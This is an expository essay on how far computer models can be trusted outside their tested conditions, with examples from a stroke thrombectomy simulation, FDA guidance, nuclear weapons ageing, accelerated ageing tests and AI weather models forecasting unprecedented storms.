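Luraghi, Bridio and colleagues (2021), in *Applicability analysis to evaluate credibility of an In Silico Thrombectomy procedure*, applied all twelve steps to a computer model of a stroke treatment. In this treatment, a doctor threads a folded mesh device, called a stent-retriever, through the arteries to a clot in the brain. The device opens and traps the clot, and the doctor pulls both back to a catheter in the neck. The model is meant to predict whether a given device will remove a given clot, so that researchers can run trials on virtual patients. It includes three commercial devices and two types of clot, red ones made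 mostly of red blood cells and white ones made mostly of the protein fibrin.

For their primary evidence, the researchers removed a clot made from sheep's blood from a 3D-printed silicone copy of a branching artery. They did this three times and compared video of the procedure with the simulation. They also removed clots from a U-shaped glass tube and a silicone funnel, compressed clots between plates, and folded and released each of the devices. The main differences between the primary test and real patients, and the evidence on each, were:

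| Difference | Primary test | Patients | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel shape | One branch with average dimensions | Each patient's own arteries | Clot removal in three differently shaped vessels |
| Vessel wall | Silicone, held only at its ends | Living artery surrounded by brain tissue | Video in which the silicone did not visibly deform; an argument that brain tissue holds arteries in place |
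| Device | EmboTrap II in one size | Various devices and sizes | Folding and release of all three devices; clot removal with EmboTrap II only |
| Clot | Red, from sheep's blood | Red or white, sometimes altered by a clot-dissolving drug | Compression of both types, with and without the drug; removal of red clots only |
| Fluid | Saline in steady flow | Blood, which a balloon mostly stops | An argument that the forces from the fluid are negligible |
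| Procedure | Device correctly placed, one operator | Placement and timing vary | Different placements in the three vessels; none on timing |

Luraghi and colleagues conclude that the model is credible for trials on virtual patients. The evidence is good for vessel shape, because they varied the shape and tested the whole procedure each time, but it is weaker for white clots. Compression tests show how a clot deforms, but removing it also depends on how easily it slides. The researchers took their friction values from a 2018 paper by Gunning and colleagues on how friction changes with fibrin content, yet they list friction among the things that stay the same between the two models. White clots contain much more fibrin than red ones, and no removal test checked whether the friction values suited white clots.

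The model also doesn't allow the clot to break. Real clots can break up during removal, and fragments may block smaller arteries. A virtual trial could therefore count some removals as successes that would leave fragments behind in a patient. The researchers acknowledge this omission when they describe the model, but when they later consider whether the model as a whole omits anything important, their entry for the clot reads "No additional questions".

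Examining differences one at a time can hide their combined effects. Three devices and two types of clot, with or without the drug, make twelve combinations, but every removal test used EmboTrap II and a red clot. One test of another device on a white clot would have addressed two gaps at once. The researchers recommend defining the context of use before designing validation tests, which would make such choices easier. They limit their conclusion to the procedure they described. Operating without the balloon, or with suction, would require a new applicability analysis.

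Readers can see these gaps because the researchers published their lists. If they had reported only a grade for applicability, a reader could hardly have discovered that nobody had tested the removal of a white clot.

### The FDA's two guidance documents

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (November 2023) is final guidance on simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence about medical devices. It covers models built from physics, known mechanisms or other first principles, and relies heavily on V&V 40. Manufacturers may compare a model with measurements from bench tests, from tissue outside the body or from living subjects, including data from past clinical trials. They may not test the model against data used to build or calibrate it. The guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech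 Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out.

The 2025 draft is for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes AI for drug discovery and for office work that doesn't affect patients or study results. The FDA recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
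3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Only the first three steps take their main ideas from V&V 40. For the fourth, the company describes the model, its training data and its tests, giving more detail if the risk is high. Like NASA, the FDA wants test data that are independent of the development data, such as data from a different clinical trial or health system. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

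If the evidence is too weak, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use. For Drug A, it might have a doctor review each participant before they go home. The FDA also recommends continuing to monitor any model that stays in use, such as one in a factory, because its performance may change as the inputs change.

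The FDA gives applicability much less space than Pathmanathan and colleagues do. It asks companies to describe how applicable their test data are to the context of use, but not to list the differences between the two and give evidence on each. It also warns about distribution shift, which it calls data drift.

The FDA's guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to an official government listing. Bilodeau (2026) reported that month in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. The FDA (2026) has since begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on its website under an executive order, so a final version of the guidance may have a different title.

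### What machine-learning models lack

*Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* (Viceconti, Lanubile et al., 2025) argues that engineers who build a model from known physics can be sure that its inputs are necessary and sufficient to predict the quantity they care about. If they repeat a test elsewhere with similar inputs, they should see a similar result. Developers of machine-learning models lack this assurance, because other factors may also affect that quantity. A model that works at one hospital may make larger errors at another, even for patients with similar inputs. The paper concludes that a machine-learning model's credibility extends only to its test sets, and recommends periodic retesting after release.

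Viceconti and colleagues define such a model's region of validity by the lowest and highest value of each input. They expect its error to stay acceptable for every combination within those limits, which is a strong assumption. If a model has ten inputs, each scaled to the same range, the limits form a ten-dimensional box. Data that filled a ball touching every side of the box would occupy only about 0.25% of its volume. Nearly all the permitted combinations would therefore lie outside the data, even though each input was within its range.

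They probably draw too sharp a contrast with physics-based models. The clot model comes from known mechanics and still leaves out fragmentation, and Crater left out the dense layer of the tile. But an engineer can read explicit equations and notice that there is no term for fragmentation, which no one can do with a trained network.

For physics-based models, the error must be small, and the paper also requires the team to separate it into parts that come from the computation, from uncertain inputs and from simplifications in the model. The team must then check that each part behaves as expected. Errors from noisy measurements, for example, should average out to zero. These checks can help the team catch errors that cancel each other out.

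### Applying the method to an AI adviser

Viceconti and colleagues consider only models that predict a continuous number, so extending applicability analysis to a chatbot goes beyond what they cover. Doctors might ask a language model whether a particular device will remove a white clot from a patient's artery, after the model has correctly answered 95% of questions about past cases. They could still carry out the early steps of an applicability analysis by stating their question and the context of use, and listing differences between the past cases and this patient. One difference is that whoever wrote up a past case had probably already picked out the facts that mattered.

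Luraghi and colleagues could consider the rigid vessel walls separately from the friction values and ask whether each suited a real patient. The doctors' language model uses the same weights for the past cases and the new one, so a list of unchanged parts would include the whole model and give them nothing specific to check. In practice, nobody can find the weights that represent friction and check whether they are right for white clots. The doctors could ask the model to explain itself, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

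They could still treat those reasons as an argument and check it independently. It would be better to have the language model write a simulation and an engineer take it through all twelve steps. The language model's past score would then matter much less, because the decision would depend on equations and tests that people could examine. The engineer would have to look hard for omissions, since the language model would have determined what the simulation included. This approach works only for problems that someone can write down as an explicit model.

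Otherwise the adviser's influence is high, because a novel problem usually comes with little other evidence. If the stakes are also high, V&V 40 calls for the most rigorous validation in the cases where relevant tests are hardest to find. A general-purpose adviser also receives thousands of different questions, each of which may be a new context of use.

Doctors can't list the parts of their judgement either, yet hospitals rely on them after exams and supervised practice. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA has asked for comments on a similar "competency-based approach" to medical devices that use generative AI. This approach could work for familiar tasks. But a medical exam is informative partly because generations of people have passed similar exams and then treated patients, so examiners know roughly what a pass implies. Developers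 would have to establish the link between a language model's exam scores and its performance in practice from scratch, and perhaps again after every major update.

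## Nuclear weapons and ageing materials, where the full test cannot be run

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992. By then it had run more than a thousand, which gave weapons designers many cases with known answers, but the weapons have kept ageing since. A weapon built in 1985 was seven years old at the last test and is now 41. Its explosives, plastics and metals have been changing slowly all that time, and no past explosion shows what a weapon of that age will do.

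Full tests could resume. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy constantly tests them in many ways, and that nobody was sure whether the president meant explosions. A year later, a return to explosive testing was still only a threat, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), an Arms Control Association speech on the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, set off an underground blast in Nevada on September 30, 2026, but NNSA (2026) describes it as a chemical explosion, meant partly to validate the models that help detect other countries' nuclear tests.

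The nuclear power industry has a similar problem with time. *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance Using Experimental Data* (King, Arsenlis and colleagues, 2012) says that the industry wants to run existing reactors for 80 years and may have to store used fuel in dry casks for hundreds of years. A single neutron-exposure experiment can take seven years. Engineers in both fields have to extrapolate, and they have better grounds for it than almost anyone else because they understand much of the physics.

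### Margins and uncertainties

In the early 2000s the US weapons laboratories developed a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to assess risk without full-system tests. *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty*, by Schroeder, Hund and Kittinger, explains that engineers compare a measure of performance with its requirement, allowing for all relevant uncertainties. The margin, M, is the distance between the predicted performance and the point of failure. Engineers often summarise the result by dividing M by the total uncertainty, U. If the ratio is well above 1, the part will still work even if the prediction is wrong by as much as anyone thinks plausible.

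Suppose a battery fails to do its job below 28 volts and engineers predict that it will deliver 31. The margin is 3 volts. Batteries of this type vary by 0.8 volts, and the engineers are unsure of the 28-volt threshold by 0.6 volts. If these two uncertainties are independent, they combine as

U = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 volt, so M/U = 3.

Suppose the batteries are 40 years old and the 31 volts comes from a model of ageing. If missing or wrong equations could make its prediction wrong by 1 volt, U rises to 1.41 and the ratio falls to 2.1. If the error could be 3 volts, U is 3.16 and the ratio is 0.95, which is too low to be reassuring. The ratio changes even though the measurements are the same, because it depends on the allowance for model-form error, the hardest of the three uncertainties to estimate.

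The way engineers combine uncertainties also matters. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) considers a system of 15 components, each with a failure probability somewhere between 0.2% and 0.7%, which fails if any component does. If every component is at the good end of its range, the system fails about 3% of the time, and if every one is at the bad end, about 10%. If the 15 probabilities vary independently and evenly across the range, the 95% interval shrinks to roughly 5.5% to 7.6%. (The Council prints 6.0% to 7.0%, which is closer to a 66% interval.)

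The Council suggests that decision-makers might prefer the narrower interval because the worst case is so extreme. That seems too optimistic for ageing components. All 15 have been exposed to the same heat and humidity for the same number of years, so if one has aged badly, the others probably have too.

Schroeder and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories add that the labs had no formal process for judging how credible such an analysis is. They warn that without one, decision-makers fall back on their trust in the person presenting the analysis.

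### Testing the parts

When engineers can't test a whole system, they can test its parts and then combinations of parts. They call this a validation hierarchy. King and colleagues illustrate it with a hypersonic cruise missile. The lowest level consists of single phenomena, such as turbulent air flowing over a simple shape or heat moving through a solid. The next level combines phenomena, such as turbulent flow over a coating that is burning away. The third level consists of subsystems, such as the one that protects the missile from heat, and the top level is the complete missile.

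Data become scarcer towards the top, and sometimes engineers can't measure the quantity they care about. The National Research Council describes a project at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how fast a space capsule's heat shield wears away at the hottest point of re-entry. No laboratory can reproduce those conditions, so the researchers checked their turbulence models against the flow of heat into the wall, because that heat drives the wear.

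The United States has not run a full test of a nuclear weapon, the top level of testing, since 1992. The Council calls the remaining argument for trusting a model the "logical" approach. It holds that if a model contains every element of the real system, each element is correct, and the model joins them correctly, its predictions must be right. The "predictive" approach instead compares the model's output with the real process. The Council writes that for parts of the weapons problem, there is no alternative to the logical approach.

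The argument is valid, but its premises are demanding. One is that the same physics governs the tested and untested conditions. Nobody seriously doubts this for basic laws, such as the conservation of energy, but it is less certain for material properties. Romero, in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, points out that even models built from first principles contain properties, such as how well a metal conducts heat, that engineers have fitted to experiments and that change with conditions. He thinks models that need refitting less often as conditions change are better at extrapolation. That sounds right, but he knows of no way to measure how often a model needs refitting.

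Another premise is that the model joins the parts correctly. A system with 15 components has 105 pairs that might affect each other, and testing each component separately tests none of those pairs. King and colleagues expect a hierarchy of tests to support small extrapolations, but they warn that for large ones, new physics or unexpected interactions could appear at the higher levels.

### How near is a softball to a baseball?

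Engineers who extrapolate usually want to say that the new case is "near" the tested ones. The National Research Council shows that "near" is hard to define with an example about dropping balls from a tower. Experimenters time a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball falling from heights of up to 60 metres, and want to predict how long a softball will take to fall 100 metres.

The domain of applicability is the set of conditions in which a model's predictions, and its stated uncertainties, are reliable. A cautious analyst would include only the three tested balls at the tested heights. A bolder one would include any ball whose radius and density fall within the range of those tested. The softball qualifies under the second definition, but its surface differs in smoothness, which affects air resistance and is not an input to the model. The Council says that defining nearness with mathematical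 rigor is still an unsolved problem. Deciding which differences matter requires knowledge of falling balls, much as applicability analysis requires knowledge of arteries.

The Council also compares two ways of handling air resistance. One model includes a physical term for drag. The other ignores drag and adds a correction proportional to the height of the drop, fitted to the measured error. To see how far such a correction can be trusted, take a softball with a terminal velocity of 29 metres per second and choose the correction that is exactly right at 60 metres:

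| Height of drop | No air resistance | With fitted correction | With physical drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.47 s | 2.68 s | 2.62 s |
| 60 m | 3.50 s | 3.92 s | 3.92 s |
| 100 m | 4.52 s | 5.21 s | 5.42 s |
| 300 m | 7.82 s | 9.91 s | 12.39 s |

Up to 60 metres, the corrected model is off by at most about 0.06 seconds. The timings in the Council's example have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, so a handful of drops would not reveal the flaw. At 300 metres the error is about 2.5 seconds, because the model's ball keeps accelerating after a real ball would have stopped accelerating.

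### Carrying a measured error to new conditions

A correction can still be useful if engineers put it in the right place. Romero (2018), in *Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation*, works through an exercise about metal beams fixed to a wall at one end and loaded at the other. The model's formula for how far the free end bends is

D = 4PL³ ÷ (EWH³),

where P is the load, L, W and H are the beam's length, width and height, and E is the stiffness of the metal. The analyst fits E to four beams tested at 20°C and then checks the model against two beams at 60°C. With the average fitted stiffness, the formula gives a deflection of about 0.262 in the exercise's units. The beams at 60°C actually bend by about 0.387.

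The simplest correction would add the missing 0.125 to every prediction. Romero instead converts the error into a change in one of the model's parameters. If that parameter is the stiffness, E, it has to fall by about a third. Both corrections fit the tested beams equally well, but they give different predictions for a beam half as long. For that beam, the uncorrected formula gives 0.033, adding 0.125 gives 0.158, and lowering the stiffness gives 0.048. The stiffness correction is far more believable because it keeps the formula's well-established dependence on length.

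Romero stresses that such a change does not repair the physics. He therefore runs the model with and without it and uses the two results to set upper and lower bounds on the correction. The bounds scale with the distance of the extrapolation, which he measures by how much the predicted quantity changes. This measure is practical, but taken literally it misses anything the model leaves out. The beam model has no term for temperature, so it would predict the same deflection at 100°C as at 60°C, and the bounds would not widen. Tests at two temperatures can't show whether the metal would lose another third of its original stiffness by 100°C or nothing more.

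The National Research Council describes one success, a study of car suspensions in which engineers drove a test vehicle over a pothole seven times and measured the error in their model's predicted loads. They then predicted the loads on a new type of vehicle, assuming the model would be wrong by the same proportion. When they drove the new vehicle over the same track, the corrected predictions proved considerably more accurate than the model alone, though not perfect. The two vehicles were similar enough in design to share a computer representation, and the engineers had physical reasons to treat the error as a proportion rather than a fixed amount.

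### Forty-eight years in six weeks

Engineers who can't wait for a material to age often heat it. Many chemical reactions follow the Arrhenius law, in which the rate is proportional to exp(−E_a/kT). Here E_a is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react, T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. If one such reaction causes the failure, a part kept at 40°C (313.15 K) should outlast one kept at 120°C (393.15 K) by a factor of

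exp[(E_a/k) × (1/313.15 − 1/393.15)].

Suppose a seal fails after 1,000 hours at 120°C, or about six weeks. Its predicted life at 40°C depends heavily on the activation energy:

| Activation energy | Lifetime factor | Predicted life at 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 196 | 22 years |
| 0.8 eV | 417 | 48 years |
| 0.9 eV | 886 | 101 years |

An error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy roughly halves or doubles the predicted lifetime. Engineers can narrow this uncertainty by testing at several temperatures. If the Arrhenius law holds, the logarithm of the lifetime plotted against 1/T is a straight line, and its slope gives the activation energy.

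But the calculation also assumes that the same reaction causes the failure at both temperatures. Suppose the seal is in a damp place, where at 40°C water condenses on it and corrodes it through in five years. In an oven at 120°C the water evaporates and the seal doesn't corrode. The oven tests could then give a perfectly straight line and a precise activation energy of 0.8 eV, but the prediction of 48 years would be almost ten times too long, and testing more seals in the oven would make it more precise without correcting it.

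A second reaction can cause trouble even if it occurs at both temperatures. For example, a reaction with an activation energy of 0.3 eV might take 20,000 hours to destroy the seal at 120°C. In the 1,000-hour test it would do only a twentieth of the damage needed for failure, and nobody would notice. Cooling to 40°C slows it by a factor of only 9.6, so it would destroy the seal by itself in about 22 years. If the damage from the two reactions adds up, the seal would last about 15 years instead of 48. A test at 80°C could reveal this, since the seal would fail about a fifth sooner than the first reaction alone predicts, but that test would take about 16 months.

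The nuclear industry has a similar worry about reactor materials. Beams of ions can do in days the damage that neutrons in a reactor do over years. But according to King and colleagues, neutrons displace atoms 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than the beams do, and also turn some atoms into other elements and change the material's chemistry. Ion-beam data alone would give modellers no reason to include those changes. King and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is "more of a physics endeavor than a statistics endeavor". They want independent experts to check whether a model includes all the relevant physics, and engineers to keep updating it with measurements from working reactors.

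### What a language model has, and what it lacks

Testers can question a language model thousands of times without damaging it, which no weapons engineer can do with a warhead. For repeated tasks, they may not need a theory of how the model works. The National Research Council makes this point about weather forecasts. Over a year of comparisons in one Oklahoma city, 90% of actual high temperatures were within 6°F of the official forecast, while the same share were within 14°F of a forecast that repeated the previous day's temperature. Anyone can use those records to choose between the two forecasts for tomorrow.

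Testers can also calculate a margin. If a language model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its users need 90%, the margin is 5 percentage points. The sampling uncertainty is about 1.35 points, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 3.7. That ratio is comfortable, but only for new questions of the same kind. If accuracy could be 10 points lower on a novel problem, the ratio drops to about 0.5. Weapons engineers can at least use physics to argue about the size of that extra uncertainty, but language model testers have no comparable theory.

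The Arrhenius law relates a seal's life at one temperature to its life at another. No known law relates a model's accuracy on solved problems to its accuracy on unsolved ones, and difficulty, unlike temperature, has no agreed scale. Developers can fit a curve to accuracy against some measure of difficulty and extend it, but King and colleagues show a straight line and a quadratic curve that fit the same data equally well and diverge widely beyond it.

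The validation hierarchy is also hard to apply to language models. A valve tested on the bench is the same kind of object as the valve in the missile, but a test of algebra does not isolate an algebra component, because the whole model answers every question. The model may solve familiar problems mostly by recalling similar ones and have to reason through an unfamiliar one. Its score on the familiar problems would then be as poor a guide to its reasoning as the oven test was to corrosion.

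Continual updating is easier to apply to AI advice. When researchers solve a problem that a language model has already answered, they can compare the two answers, much as engineers check predictions of ageing against steel from a working reactor. But the steel ages gradually, so each inspection tests the predictions under conditions close to those the engineers need to predict next. By contrast, the next problem someone brings to a language model may be nothing like the last one solved.

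## AI weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Weather services traditionally forecast by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Since 2022, developers have also trained neural networks on past weather without giving them those equations. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physics-based model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such network, GraphCast, beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast (HRES) on 90% of 1,380 measures.

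Those scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so the most violent storms hardly affect them. A physics-based model applies the same equations to a record storm as to ordinary weather, while a neural network relies only on what it learned from its training examples. As the climate warms, more of the weather will lie outside those examples.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

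In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strong storms from a network's training data to test how it would handle storms stronger than any in that data. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. They used FourCastNet, which predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead from their current values, then repeats the step from its own prediction.

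They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, in hectopascals (hPa). The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics roughly indicates a storm of Category 3 or higher, and they counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5, the top of the scale. They then made five versions of the 1979–2015 training data:

| Version | What the researchers removed |
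|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same amount of data, chosen at random but sparing all the strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Moments below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Moments below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

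The random version shows whether losing a quarter of the data does any harm by itself. The researchers trained FourCastNet five times on each version, from different random starting values, producing 25 models. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each model ran 51 forecasts per storm, starting from slightly different states of the atmosphere, so each storm had 255 forecasts per version.

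In a typical case, Hurricane Lee in 2023, winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and random versions fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen again. Their predicted pressures stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five days, at least 10 hPa too high for Category 5. A forecaster using them would have warned of a moderate Category 3 storm.

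The results for the other storms were similar. When forecasts started a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the models did reasonably well for about a day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts started after the pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the models predicted that the storm would weaken. No forecast reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to blow up.

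None of this showed in the usual scores. The full, random and no-strong-cyclone versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 storms. The no-strong-cyclone version also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare.

### What carried over from one ocean to another

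The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better. They predicted that every Category 5 storm tested in that basin would strengthen, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the version trained on all the data. It did worse on the other 10, perhaps because it had fewer intense storms to learn from.

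All the models were trained on examples of low pressure, since even the data without strong tropical cyclones contained many midlatitude storms below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones are driven by the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm, and training on midlatitude storms did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones.

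FourCastNet could forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but not one stronger than any in its training data. An engineer would expect better from a physical model. The forecasts failed even though Category 2 and Category 5 cyclones obey the same laws, which meets the requirement that the physics stay the same.

The researchers also checked whether the models had learned one of those laws. Around a cyclone, above the layer of air slowed by the surface, wind and pressure should approximately satisfy

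g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the full version and the one without strong cyclones broke this balance. The full version predicted strong storms fairly well without respecting the equation. Forcing a network to respect it might therefore do little for storms it has never seen.

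In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead, while another network, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm. The training data did contain comparable or heavier rain from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers think GraphCast learned from those storms, which they call translocation. They lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast without them, so this remains an inference. It is consistent with GraphCast's poor forecasts of rainfall that was extreme for the whole hemisphere.

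### The argument over records

Sun and Hassanzadeh's team chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because retraining it takes little compute, but they expected the same weakness in newer networks that learn in the same way. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three of these newer networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on every local record for heat, cold or wind over land in 2020. There were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid point and time separately. The networks mostly beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate for all three kinds of record at nearly all lead times. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

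Even the best possible forecast of the average can produce that growing error, so the error alone doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate. These networks learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature on each of many days has a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, so the best forecast of the average is 38°C. The days that exceed 40°C will average about 41.1°C, which makes the forecast look 3.1°C too low. On days above 42°C it will look 4.7°C too low. HRES is a single physical simulation and doesn't shrink towards the average in this way. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues raise this objection in *Beyond the record* (2026). They also find that the ranking for temperature records can reverse when the reference data change, though HRES kept its advantage in forecasting the strength of record winds whichever reference they used.

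Zhang and his co-authors knew about the selection problem, so they repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record. HRES still outperformed the AI models. This problem weakens their explanation for the growing errors more than it weakens their ranking of the models.

A fairer test uses networks that produce many possible forecasts, as weather services do. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but WeatherNext 2 still had better overall scores for extremes.

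A model can also score better overall while forecasting the extreme events themselves worse. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics-based ensemble in two-day forecasts of heat at least two local standard deviations above the old record. But on the 28 occasions when such heat occurred, its forecasts were 18% worse. Its better overall score came from raising fewer false alarms, which is useful but is a different skill from predicting the heat.

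These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. A record temperature for Oslo may be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, and a global network's training data include Madrid. Success at forecasting local records is therefore mostly evidence of translocation, which means applying patterns learned from one region to another. To test extrapolation, researchers need events more extreme than every similar event in the training data, and few studies include such events.

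### Possible remedies

KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) alter real storms to create ones that could be used this way. With small changes to the starting conditions, they turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This does not show whether training on such storms would improve forecasts of real ones.

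*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial counterpart to the cyclone experiment. The researchers withheld 96 of the most extreme periods of Texas rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, from a network called StormGen. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But the researchers had specified that StormGen should produce an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme and failed to do so.

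Combining neural networks with physics-based models has the best record so far. Messori and colleagues describe a study that fed large-scale conditions from Pangu-Weather into a detailed physics-based model. For the heaviest rain in the July 2023 floods in northern China, this combination extended useful forecasts from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

### When equal scores mean equal models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), a large team mostly at Google, gave the name "underspecification" to the general problem of models that perform equally well on tests but differently in use. The same training procedure can produce many such models, and no one can tell from the test scores which of them will work outside the test.

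An epidemic is a simple illustration. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − γ, where β is the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery. If infections grow by 0.1 per day, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 fit the data, and so do β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4. In the standard model, the largest share of people infected at once is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/γ.

The first pair of values gives a peak of about 15% and the second about 2%. Measuring how long people stay infectious would distinguish between the two pairs, but collecting more data on early growth would not.

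The FourCastNet versions had different training data, so they are not a pure case of underspecification, but they show that the problem is wider than random variation in training. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found another example in two finished models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. Their global scores differed by about 1%. Around cyclones, GenCast was 3–5% better for most of the forecast period, but FourCastNet 3 predicted peak winds more accurately for the first six days. Someone choosing between them would have to decide which error matters more and test for that.

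A year after D'Amour's paper, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar data and on shifted data, such as new photographs or satellite images. Its results were more encouraging, because models that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the shifted data too. The correlation was weaker for some artificially altered images and for tissue samples.

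This correlation ranks models but gives little indication of how good the best one will be. Two models that score 90% and 95% on familiar cases could score 50% and 60% on new ones and still fit the pattern perfectly. Results from 2026 suggest that even the ranking holds only sometimes. In the heat study by Wessel and colleagues, the order stayed the same. WeatherNext 2, a second network and the corrected physics-based ensemble improved on the raw ensemble by 25%, 17% and 14% respectively for temperature in general, and by 24%, 21% and 14% for the occurrence of records. But in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, two networks were about 19% worse than the physics-based ensemble on wind in general and 16–19% better on record winds.

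The ranking should hold when the same skill produces success on both kinds of case, but it can reverse when a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a label on a hospital's scans agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. A model that reads the label scores 95%, and one that examines the tissue scores 90%. At a hospital where the labels are random, the label-reading model drops to 50% on a yes-or-no diagnosis, while the tissue-examining model may stay near 90%. Underspecification, like a shortcut, matters when the new cases depend on something the test did not measure.

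### What a warning system can notice

Developers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. Some measure how far a new input lies from the training data, and others run several models and treat disagreement as a warning. Either kind might have helped with some of the storms above, but not all.

If the training data included no tropical cyclone below 988 hPa, a detector could easily flag one at 960 hPa. It would have to compare the storm with other tropical cyclones, though, because 960 hPa would look less unusual among all the world's storms. The Dubai storm was harder to flag because the wind and the humidity were each within the local range and only their combination was new. A detector would have caught it only by checking the two together. Yet GraphCast forecast that storm well, so unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to wrong answers.

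The forecasts that started before a cyclone strengthened past 988 hPa are more troubling, because their inputs were ordinary. The models never predicted that the storm would become unprecedented, so checking their predictions for anything unusual would also have revealed little. Disagreement between forecasts would not have revealed the early error on Hurricane Lee, since every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken at first. Agreement between different networks is also weak reassurance, because Zhang and colleagues found that they tend to make errors on the same events.

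No detector can notice a change in something it does not measure, such as the temperature that Romero's beam formula left out.

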